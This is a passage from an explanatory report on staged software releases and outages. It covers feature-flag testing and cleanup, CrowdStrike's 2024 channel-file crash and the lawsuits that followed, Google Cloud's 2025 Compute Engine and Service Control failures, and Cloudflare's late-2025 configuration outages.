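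Teams can also test every pair of settings instead of every combination. With three flags, this takes four tests instead of eight. One test has all the flags off, and each of the other three has a different pair on. Meinicke and colleagues suggest borrowing such methods from research on configurable software. The difference grows with the number of flags, but pairwise tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. Even checking pairs is a large task for Office, which has about 72 million possible pairs of flags.

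### Turning off a flag at Google Compute Engine

Turning a flag off can cause an outage even when the code has not changed. Google Compute Engine rents virtual machines to customers. On May 19, 2025, a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag that controlled how one part of the service reported the machines' states to other parts, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). The checks that should have made the change gradual did not run, so it spread quickly.

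The change affected Spot machines, which Google rents out on the condition that it can take them back. Machines that were shutting down got stuck, and the resulting backlog slowed work on other kinds of machine. In two US regions, the typical time to create, change or delete a machine rose from seconds to minutes, and the slowest operations took hours. Machines already running kept working because the fault affected the control plane, not the data plane.

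Google's outage began at 20:23 Pacific time, and monitoring alerted engineers at 21:08. They did not begin the rollback until 03:29, more than six hours later. The rollback took 26 minutes, but the incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, until 05:05. An automatic rollback could have saved most of that time if it had detected the symptoms. Unlike Knight's rollback, Google's restored a setting that worked with the code already on the servers.

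Hodgson recommends using "off" for a feature's old behavior and "on" for its new behavior. Operators can then turn the flag off in an emergency, as long as the old behavior still works. After a flag has been on for everyone for a year, turning it off may run code that nobody has used with the rest of the current system, so operators need to stage and monitor that change too. They also need to test kill switches, as Cloudflare learned when one failed in 2025.

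### How stale flags build up

A flag becomes stale when its code no longer needs two paths. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes how Google finds stale flags by looking for values that have not changed for a long time. A kill switch that nobody has needed for years would also look stale by that test alone. DoorDash looks for flags that nobody has modified for 90 days, but keeps a list of exceptions.

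*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) tracked flags in two large open-source programs. Developers of Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, added 603 flags and removed 448 over about eight and a half years. GitLab's developers added 3,442 and removed 3,038 in five years. Some of the recorded changes came from reorganizing the code, but both programs ended up with more active flags than they started with.

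Half of the flags in Kubernetes lasted at least 734 days, compared with 185 days in GitLab. Kubernetes had eight active flags that were older than any it had removed, and GitLab had 25. Developers had meant these flags to be temporary. Flags can disappear faster elsewhere. In 12 Python projects, developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks, according to research that *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) summarizes.

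Some teams set a removal date when they create a flag. The messaging company Slack alerts developers who miss the date, according to *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019). Other teams add removal to their task lists, but one practitioner complained that the work was always due "next week". Hodgson describes a stricter method, in which an expired flag makes a test fail or even stops the program from starting. Stopping the program forces someone to deal with the flag, but could cause an outage.

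DoorDash had more than 56,000 flags in May 2026, including 1,659 stale ones, and its developers were creating about 2,300 more each month. The company estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours. It now uses AI agents that look up the flag's live value, ask an engineer to confirm it, then edit the code and run tests. Engineers accepted the agents' changes for 45 of 50 flags, 14 of them after revisions. The average cost was $4.79 per flag.

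In the other five cases, the agents left some of the unused code behind, and engineers had to remove it. Chandratre and Datar observed no new faults from the 50 removals, but they tested their own system at one company and ran it only once on each flag. They and Tërnava measure how flags accumulate, not how often old flags cause outages. Chandratre and Datar, Hodgson, and Schröder and colleagues all cite Knight as evidence that old flags can be dangerous.

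## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a content update sent to every machine at once

On July 19, 2024, the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to customers around the world, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) lists airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines among the services disrupted. CrowdStrike released its program code in stages, but the faulty file held configuration data, which the company sent to everyone at once. Knight, by contrast, had installed its new trading code on a few servers at a time and missed one.

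### Two delivery routes

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor, which runs on each of a customer's computers and looks for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can detect when programs start and files change, and block harmful ones. But a fault in the kernel stops the whole computer. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory that isn't there, whereas if kernel code does the same, Windows itself halts and shows the "blue screen of death".

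CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated its sensors in two ways. New code, which it calls Sensor Content, arrived only as part of a new sensor version. CrowdStrike tested each version, installed it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters and then offered it to all customers. A customer could take the newest version or stay one or two versions behind, and could choose differently for different machines. A hospital, for example, could put the newest version on office laptops and keep ward computers two versions behind.

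Rapid Response Content consists of patterns for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sent these from its cloud in "channel files", which the sensor saved to disk and read as it ran. A program called the Content Validator checked new patterns before publication, but CrowdStrike then released them without a canary or rings. Customers' version policies controlled only the sensor's code, so a machine two versions behind received the same channel file as one with the newest version. The July file could crash any Windows machine whose sensor was version 7.11 or later, and CrowdStrike had released 7.11 in February.

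Rapid Response Content is neither code nor a kernel driver (a program that runs inside the kernel), as CrowdStrike stresses. But CrowdStrike's kernel driver used this content, so an error in it could do as much damage as an error in the driver. Microsoft's certification program tests each new sensor version with the channel files that exist at the time, so it can't catch errors in files that CrowdStrike publishes later.

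### Twenty-one fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers. A Template Type, which is part of the sensor's code, defines fields for describing an attack. A Template Instance is a set of values for those fields, and CrowdStrike delivers it in a channel file. Sensor 7.11 introduced a Template Type for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. When a program creates a pipe, the sensor gathers information about the event, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares that information with the Template Instances.

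The definition of the new form had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

A smaller example shows why nobody noticed the missing value. Suppose a form has three fields: the pipe's name, the program that created it and the user's account. The sensor supplies only the name and the program. As long as engineers enter "any" for the account, the interpreter doesn't need that value and everything works. The first time an engineer enters "administrator", the interpreter tries to read an account name from memory where the sensor never put one.

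An entry that means "any" is called a wildcard. CrowdStrike used one in the 21st field throughout its tests and early releases, so the mismatch got past five separate checks:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No step compared the number of fields with the number of values supplied |
| 12 automated test cases | All used a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on March 5 | The test form accepted any value |
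| Four live releases, March 5 to April 24 | None used the 21st value |
| Content Validator on July 19 | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

The validator was the last check before customers received the file, and it relied on the same wrong information as the engineers who wrote the new form. Engineers fill in forms on a screen that takes its fields from a definitions file. The validator checked the completed form against that same definitions file, so an entry in the 21st field looked correct. A check against the sensor would have found only 20 values. Two checks that share a wrong assumption can fail together, as Brooker's two machines can when both receive the same bad change.

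On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more forms, one of which required a particular match in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a relevant event, the interpreter tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 memory addresses. This out-of-bounds read returned whatever came after the end of the list, and the interpreter used it as an address. The code checked only that this address was not zero. In the crash that CrowdStrike analyzed, the address was invalid, and Windows halted when the driver tried to read from it. Checking the length of the list first would have prevented the out-of-bounds read.

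CrowdStrike says it trusted the new releases partly because the earlier ones had succeeded. The form had been in live use for 136 days, far longer than any normal bake time, but no machine had used the 21st field in that period.

### Why the revert left machines broken

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Google's Compute Engine rollback in 2025 took longer.

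The revert protected any machine that had not yet received the file. A laptop that was off all night and started at 05:30 never got the bad version. Macs and Linux machines were not affected.

A machine that had already crashed had to start up and connect to the internet before it could download the good version, but the bad file was still on its disk. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs, so the machine could read the bad file and crash again before downloading the good one.

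Unlike Knight, CrowdStrike restored a good version, but it had no reliable way to deliver it to the machines that needed it.

Staff often had to repair these machines by hand, starting each one in a recovery mode, deleting the bad channel file and restarting the machine. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key. Delta Air Lines says it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*.

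Most companies were fully back within days, but some took weeks, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, which puts recovery at 97% of affected devices by July 24. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that by the evening of July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it was almost back to normal. But it includes all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, even those that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of service may have been higher than 1%.

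It took nearly 11 days to reach that level, about 200 times as long as the revert.

### Illustration: a 1% first ring

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a random 1% of those machines and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have crashed. With a first group of 0.1%, the number would have been about 8,500.

Even 85,000 crashes would be a serious outage, more than twice the number of servers that Delta says it reset. CrowdStrike's own computers, which already received new sensor versions first, would have made a better first ring. If the file had crashed them, CrowdStrike could have withheld it from every customer.

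This fault would also have been much easier to detect than the rare errors that can take a canary a day or more to reveal. It could crash a computer at the next relevant event, so a canary would probably have revealed it within a few minutes. But a crashed computer can't report its own errors, so a canary that counted only error reports might have looked healthy. The operator would have had to treat a sudden loss of contact as a failure.

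A small first ring is especially valuable when people have to repair machines by hand, because each machine waits longer when more are broken. Suppose Delta had 250 technicians who could each repair four servers an hour. They would need 40 working hours to repair 40,000 servers, and the average server would wait about 20 of those hours. If a random 1% of the servers had crashed, the same technicians could have repaired all 400 in about half an hour. Reducing the number of crashed servers by a factor of 100 would therefore have reduced total downtime by a factor of several thousand.

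That benefit depends on which machines are in the ring. If CrowdStrike had filled its 1% with all the machines from a few companies, any of those companies could still have lost every server at once.

### The case for speed

CrowdStrike had good reasons for a fast route. A pattern that detects a new attack is most useful while attackers are still using that attack against unprepared targets, and a staged rollout delays it for the later rings. At AWS's typical pace of four or five business days for a worldwide release, some customers would stay open to a known attack for most of a week. Sending patterns as data also lets CrowdStrike respond to new threats without the risks of changing its kernel code.

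Weber (2024), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices*, makes a similar argument about Microsoft's competing product. Microsoft may update its threat information several times a day, so it can't test those updates for weeks, as it does its monthly software releases. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* compares CrowdStrike's outage with a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, an internet company that faces a similar trade-off between fast protection and gradual release.

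The right delay depends on the threat. Suppose an attack is infecting 1,000 customer machines an hour, and a new pattern would stop it. If CrowdStrike sends the pattern to 1% of machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, the delay allows 990 infections. If the pattern is as faulty as the one in July, the delay prevents about 8.4 million crashes. Assuming an infection and a crash do equal harm, the wait is worthwhile if more than one update in 8,500 is that faulty.

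An infection may be much worse than a crash, particularly if the attacker steals or destroys data. If it does 100 times as much harm, the wait is worthwhile only if more than one update in 85 is that faulty. An hour could then be too long during a fast-moving attack. But CrowdStrike could shorten the wait to six minutes, which would lower the threshold to one in 850 and still leave time to notice immediate crashes. These figures are invented, except for the 8.5 million, but they illustrate why an urgent update may justify a shorter wait rather than none.

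The July update doesn't seem to have been urgent. CrowdStrike says it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and does not say it was a response to an attack in progress. The company had not released an update of this type for almost three months. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm.

### Changes at CrowdStrike

To fix the mismatch, CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply 21 values and made its build tools check that the number of values matches the number of fields. It added the missing length check to the interpreter and planned to send that fix to sensors as far back as version 7.11 by August 9, 2024. It began testing every field with something other than a wildcard, and testing every new completed form instead of only the first. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

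CrowdStrike says that these repairs make the same failure impossible. They help less against faults that nobody has thought to test for, so the company also introduced staged rollouts for Rapid Response Content. New patterns now go to a canary and then through rings, with bake time after each step. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis doesn't give the size of the rings or the length of the bake time, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how many machines a similar fault would now reach.

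Customers can also choose where and when to install these updates, and can subscribe to notes on what each one contains. This gives them some of the control over content that they already had over sensor versions. A cautious customer can let others install an update first, but then it also gets the new protection later. It may choose differently for a payment server that attackers often target than for a machine that controls hospital equipment on an isolated network.

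### Microsoft's practice and its rules for vendors

Microsoft also has two ways of releasing updates to Defender for Endpoint, its own security product. Monthly software updates may change kernel code, so Microsoft tests them for weeks before releasing them to one ring of devices at a time. The first ring covers Microsoft's own staff and includes millions of devices. The more frequent threat updates go only to parts of Defender that run in user mode, outside the kernel, where a fault is much less likely to crash the whole computer.

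Microsoft also releases the threat updates gradually, first to its own devices, then to customers who have asked for early access, and then to everyone else in steps. Weber says Microsoft can deal with a problem through the cloud within minutes. That is much easier when the faulty component runs in user mode, because the computer usually keeps working and can receive the repair. CrowdStrike's July file had neither protection, since the kernel driver used it and every customer could receive it at once.

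Weber's account is a company's description of its own product, published less than a month after a competitor's outage. It doesn't report how often threat updates fail or how many faults the rings catch, but it shows that a large security vendor considers staging compatible with several updates a day.

Microsoft met security vendors and government officials in September 2024 to discuss the outage. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) calls gradual release a core principle of safe deployment, but notes that the meeting was not meant for making decisions. By June 2025, Microsoft required vendors in its Microsoft Virus Initiative, a partnership program for makers of security software, to release updates gradually, use rings, monitor the results and test their procedures for handling incidents, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*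 (2025). CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards.

The announcement doesn't specify a minimum ring size or waiting time, so a vendor that waits five minutes between rings and one that waits a day could both describe their releases as gradual. It also doesn't explain how Microsoft checks that vendors comply.

Microsoft is also trying to reduce the damage a faulty security product can do to each machine. In 2025, it announced a private preview of Windows features that would let vendors run their products outside the kernel. Vendors disagree about how far to move their products out of the kernel. At the 2024 meeting, the security company ESET insisted that kernel access remain an option so that products can detect and block future threats. CrowdStrike had said a month earlier that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

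Microsoft developed "quick machine recovery" for computers that can't start, which delivers repairs through the recovery system built into Windows. It could send a fix to many broken machines at once without a technician visiting each one. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default for home users and let businesses using the professional editions decide for themselves. An airline would therefore need to enable it before an outage to benefit from it.

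### The scale of the damage

ITPro cites an estimate of $5.4 billion for the cost to affected companies, but doesn't explain the calculation. CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in 11 days, which reduced the company's market value by $25 billion. Neither figure measures the harm to patients, passengers or people trying to call 911.

*Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report CrowdStrike filed in March 2026, lists the company's own expenses from the incident as about $60 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $118 million in the next. Its report for the following quarter adds $18 million, bringing the total to about $196 million after expected insurance payments. The company expects further legal costs.

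Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, which affected more than a million customers. United Airlines canceled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million. The difference between the airlines suggests the damage depended partly on how quickly each CrowdStrike customer could recover. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and say Delta refused offers of help.

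### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on October 25, 2024, accusing it of gross negligence, partly for releasing the update without staged deployments or adequate testing. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, blaming Delta's negligence for the unusually large number of cancellations and delays, according to Security Management.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to continue. She ruled that Delta's allegations were sufficient to state a claim for gross negligence, but she did not find that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. Delta can now try to prove that claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

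The judge was describing Delta's allegation when she said that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, a remark news reports often quote. The allegation is plausible because, by CrowdStrike's technical account, the fault could crash a machine soon after it received the file. CrowdStrike also acknowledges that it should release this kind of content in stages. But a mistaken practice is not necessarily gross negligence, and the court has not decided whether this one was.

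Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass, saying that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. CrowdStrike argues that its contract authorized it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation. The two delivery routes may explain part of this dispute, because if Delta's choice applied only to new sensor versions, Rapid Response Content would still have arrived automatically. The judge allowed Delta to pursue the separate question of whether it had agreed to that.

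The judge dismissed a fraud claim about statements CrowdStrike made before the companies signed their June 2022 contract. Delta had already withdrawn other claims, including one for product liability. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the contract caps any remaining liability at less than $10 million, under 2% of the loss Delta claims.

Federal courts have rejected two other groups of claims without deciding whether the release was negligent. In June 2025, a judge dismissed airline passengers' claims, ruling that the federal Airline Deregulation Act barred them. An appeals court upheld that decision in May 2026, and a passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*). The same judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026, ruling that they had not adequately alleged an intent to defraud investors,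 and that judgment is now final.

CrowdStrike said in its report for the quarter ended April 30, 2026, that discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, was still under way in Delta's case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in June that both companies' suits were still pending.

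## Google Cloud, June 2025: staged code and unstaged data

Like CrowdStrike, Google released new code gradually but sent the code's input data everywhere at once. On June 12, 2025, the program that approves requests to Google's services crashed in every region because of one faulty record. The outage disrupted more than 80 products, including Gmail, Google Drive and many cloud services. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces in full the incident report Google published the next day, and includes the updates Google posted during the outage.

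### The program that checks requests

Customers' software sends requests to Google Cloud through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define how one program can ask another to do something. If the online shop stores its product photos on Google Cloud, its website sends an API request to save each one. Google first checks that the shop has permission and has not exceeded its quota, the amount of a service that a customer may use.

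These checks depend on a program called Service Control. According to Google Cloud, a service built on this system calls Service Control to approve each request and reports to it with each response. One faulty program could therefore disrupt many unrelated products. While Service Control was crashing, customers received 503 ("service unavailable") errors.

Service Control is part of the control plane, so virtual machines that were already running kept working. But new API requests needed a new decision from Service Control, so customers might not have been able to start another machine or change a setting.

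Google runs Service Control separately in each region, and each region has its own database of policies. This limits the damage from a local hardware failure or a bad code release that has reached only one region. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied every policy change to all the regional databases almost instantly.

### Two weeks without a trigger

On May 29, Google began releasing code for additional quota checks, one region at a time. The faulty part of the code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. Every region looked healthy, so the release continued.

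The policy change, made on June 12 at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, contained blank fields. Google's short initial report attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update. The full report doesn't describe the change as automated and says Google froze manual policy pushes after the outage, so it is unclear whether a person made the change.

The policy reached every region within seconds. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains that the new code then followed a null pointer, which means it tried to use data that didn't exist. The code couldn't handle this error, so Service Control crashed. When it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem, but Google could repair its own servers remotely.

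Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares the new code to a land mine that nobody stepped on during the rollout. A rollout provides evidence only about code that runs. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the new code has a serious fault. If the code never runs, the rollout will go smoothly whether or not the fault exists, so their estimate should stay at 10%. If the code runs 300 times without crashing, they can be 95% confident that it crashes in fewer than about 1% of similar cases, because a 1% crash rate would produce 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

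Waiting longer would not have helped unless a policy that triggered the bug had arrived during the wait. The outage came 14 days after the release began, already much longer than a typical worldwide release takes at AWS.

Google could have counted how often the new code ran in each region and paused the rollout when the count stayed at zero, similar to AWS's minimum activity requirement. This would have shown that the first region had provided no evidence that the code worked, but it might not have revealed the fault. If the blank fields alone caused the crash, the code could have processed thousands of complete policies without trouble. Engineers therefore need to know which inputs the code has handled as well as how often it has run.

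### The red button

Google had prepared a kill switch, or "red button", for the new code. It made Service Control skip the faulty check, so engineers did not have to reinstall the old version. The times below are measured from 10:49, when Google says the outage began. Google gives the first four only approximately.

| Time since the start | Event |
|---:|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
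| 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The red button has reached every region |
| 57 minutes | Google posts its first public notice |
| 1 hour 59 minutes | All regions except us-central1, in Iowa, have recovered |
| 3 hours | The main outage ends in us-central1 |
| 7 hours 29 minutes | The last affected product recovers |

Engineers found the cause in ten minutes, then took 15 minutes to prepare the red button and another 15 to distribute it. Google doesn't explain why a switch that came with the code needed preparation. If it had been ready when engineers found the cause, recovery could have begun about 15 minutes earlier. Even so, the engineers acted much faster than they had in the Compute Engine outage three weeks before.

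They could also have tried to correct the policy, and the corrected version might have spread as quickly as the faulty one. Google doesn't say whether anyone considered this.

Google's first public notice was late because the outage had taken down its status page. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. One customer's notice, Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reported problems with Google's APIs 19 minutes before Google did, and was later updated to say that the outage was disrupting web checkout and payments. GitLab's services were affected for 2 hours 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare also had problems, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* (2025). Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its part of the outage because it had chosen to depend on an outside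 supplier.

### Why the largest region recovered last

Once the red button was in place, Service Control could start without crashing, but in some of the larger regions so many copies of it restarted together that they overloaded the database holding their policies. Google calls this a herd effect, which occurs when many programs start or retry at the same time and send a burst of requests to a shared resource.

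Suppose 1,000 copies of Service Control restart in the same second, and each must read its policies from a database that can complete 200 reads a second. The database works on all the reads at once, so each would take five seconds. But each copy times out after one second and tries again. The database keeps working on reads that have already timed out, so none of the copies can start.

With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, usually twice as long as before. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, because all 1,000 copies wait the same amount of time and then retry together. Randomized exponential backoff adds a random delay to each wait. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* recommends this method for retrying after API errors, with a wait of at least one second after a 503 error.

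In this example, the random delay can be as long as the basic wait:

| Retry | Wait before it | Approximate peak, if every copy is still trying |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1–2 seconds | 1,000 reads a second |
| 2 | 2–4 seconds | 500 reads a second |
| 3 | 4–8 seconds | 250 reads a second |
| 4 | 8–16 seconds | 125 reads a second |

By the fourth retry, the database can keep up, and every copy has its policies within about 35 seconds of the restart. If the delays were random but did not double, the copies would always retry within the same one-second period, and the database would still receive five times as many reads as it could complete.

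A region with only 100 copies would not have this problem, because the same database could complete all 100 reads in half a second. Google doesn't publish the number of copies in each region, but its smaller regions did recover first.

Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, so engineers limited how quickly new copies of it could start and sent some of the database traffic to databases that serve several regions. Google says us-central1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, probably counting from the start of the outage. ITPro adds this to the 40 minutes for the red button, but that total would run past the end of the main outage.

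Hochstein points out that a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal operation, which makes this kind of overload hard to test for. An ordinary canary would probably have missed it, because a few restarting servers would not overload the database.

### Would a feature flag have caught the fault?

Google uses feature flags to turn on a feature one region and one project at a time, starting with its own internal projects. It says that if a flag had protected the new code, "the issue would have been caught in staging". Hochstein asks how Google can know this, given that the fault did not appear in the live system until two weeks after the rollout.

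The answer depends on when the triggering data arrives:

| Flag when the blank policy arrives | Result |
|---|---|
| Off everywhere | Nothing crashes until engineers turn the flag on in the first region |
| On in one region | Service Control crashes in that region |
| On everywhere | Service Control crashes everywhere, as it did on June 12 |

Google's claim therefore holds only if the triggering data is present at an early stage. Without that data, turning on the flag one region at a time would have repeated the original rollout. Every stage would have passed, and the flag would have been on everywhere by the time the blank policy arrived.

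Google may have had a different sequence in mind, in which engineers left the flag off until they were ready to use the new checks, then created a policy for an internal project and turned on the flag there. That would have run the new code early, but it would have caught this fault only if the policy also had blank fields, or if engineers had deliberately tested one that did.

Enabling a flag for only one project might also fail to protect the others. The null pointer crashed the whole program, not just the request that triggered it. If an internal project shared Service Control with paying customers, a crash it caused could have interrupted service for all of them in that region. To avoid that risk, Google would have had to give internal projects their own copies of Service Control or run the test outside the live system.

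The flag would still have been useful. The new check was on by default, and the red button could turn it off only after something went wrong. A flag that was off by default would have let Google choose when and where to take the risk. Hochstein wonders why the code had a red button but no flag, since in his experience engineers build such buttons on top of flags. Google wrote its report in about a day and did not explain why there was no flag.

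### The promised repairs

Google promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. It also promised to test error handling better and to make sure its systems use randomized exponential backoff. *Google Cloud's outage should not have happened* (ebellani, 2025) calls for Google to design its most critical systems so that such failures are impossible, not just less likely. For example, some programming languages can reject code that doesn't specify what to do when a value is missing. This could prevent a null-pointer crash, but not a well-formed policy with the wrong quota.

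Google's most direct way to limit the spread of the fault is to release global data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems. The drawback is that regions will temporarily have different data. Suppose Google raises the shop's quota from 1,000 to 2,000 requests a minute, and the change takes a day to reach every region. At 1,500 requests a minute, the shop would work normally in one region and receive errors in another. Hochstein asks whether such inconsistencies will cause a future outage.

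BTW Media's *One policy every region* suggests sending a new policy everywhere but leaving it inactive until each region has tested it. All regions could then adopt it at nearly the same time, and a region could keep using its last good policy if the new one failed. An urgent change would still have to wait for the tests.

Google also promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that "fail open", so that a request can proceed if one of the checks breaks. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, already requires some programs that use the quota system to let an operation continue after certain quota-server errors. Google may send such errors deliberately so that programs don't come to depend on the quota system.

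Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, since the main risk is that some customers temporarily exceed their limits. It would be dangerous for a permission check, because someone could gain access to another customer's files. BTW Media makes the same distinction. Because of this difference, Google needs to separate the checks before it can let some of them fail open.

Google also promised to notify customers faster and to keep its monitoring and status pages working when Google Cloud is down. The incident report gives no deadlines for any of these repairs, and Google doesn't appear to have announced since then that they are complete. BTW Media has called on Google to publish the status of the repairs and explain how it tested them.

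Google has had at least one similar outage since then, in a different service. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter for its Gemini AI models activated code that failed on certain requests. Monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the old configuration and added capacity, and the outage ended after 1 hour 58 minutes. Google then promised mandatory validation checks during rollouts. The outage shows that a configuration change could still activate faulty code in a live Google service eight months after the June 2025 outage, but not whether Google had finished the repairs to Service Control.

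Google does publish completion dates for some repairs. After a power failure at a UK data center in October 2026, it listed actual or expected dates for most of its work on the building's electrical systems.

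## Cloudflare, November and December 2025: instant configuration changes and a kill switch that failed

Cloudflare had two large outages 17 days apart in late 2025. Its network carries roughly 20% of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). Websites use it to deliver pages quickly and filter out attacks, so when Cloudflare fails, visitors get an error page even if the website is working. Both outages began when Cloudflare sent a configuration change to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare released software in stages but not configuration, much as CrowdStrike had a fast route for content.

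### A gradual change that caused sudden failures

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. A machine-learning model calculates the score from traits of the request, called features, and a feature file lists the features to use. Bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every server.

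In its post-mortem of the November 18 outage, Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault to the database that produced this file. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the database's permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. The query used to build the feature file listed every column of a table with a certain name, without specifying a database. It had always returned one set of columns, but with the new permissions it also returned the copies in a second database.

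The online shop could make the same mistake if it counted its products by listing every catalog entry its staff could see. If the staff then gained access to the warehouse's copy of the catalog, the shop would count every product twice.

Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the duplicates took the file past the limit. Cloudflare says they more than doubled the number of rows but doesn't give the file's exact size. On the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, the oversized file caused a crash and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots could also have blocked real people.

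Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and a file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part. If they had updated a quarter of the database, each new file would have a 25% chance of being bad, so about three of the 12 files in an hour would be bad. Because each file went to every server, all the servers would have the fault about a quarter of the time, leaving no healthy group to compare them with. An ordinary canary on a quarter of the servers would have kept the fault off the rest, which could then serve as the comparison.

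Checks on the database itself would probably have passed, because the updated parts were returning accurate results for the query. The harm appeared in another system, which relied on the old results.

The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the network, describes tests that could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers did not expect an internal error to behave this way, and after a recent series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic, some of them suspected another. Cloudflare's status page, which ran entirely outside its network, then went down by coincidence, and this made an attack seem more likely. Eventually every part of the database had the new permissions, so every file was bad and the network stayed down.

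### Three hours from detection to a good file

Cloudflare gives the start of the outage as 11:20 in the text of its post-mortem and 11:28 in the timeline. In a later post, it says the network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. The times below come from the timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---:|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
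| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the newer proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The good file reaches the whole network |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Cloudflare detected the problem in three minutes but needed another two hours and six minutes to identify the file as the trigger. The first symptoms appeared in Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare services use, so engineers spent much of that time trying to repair it. Restoring a good file took another 53 minutes. Staff had to put it into the distribution queue by hand and force the proxy to restart.

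A faster rollback could have saved at most those 53 minutes. A record of every recent change, including changes to databases that feed the network, might have saved more if engineers had used it to find the 11:05 permission change sooner.

### The kill switch in December

On December 5, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Its web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests, holds the body of each request in memory while checking it. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that raised the size limit for this memory from 128 KB to 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025).

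During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

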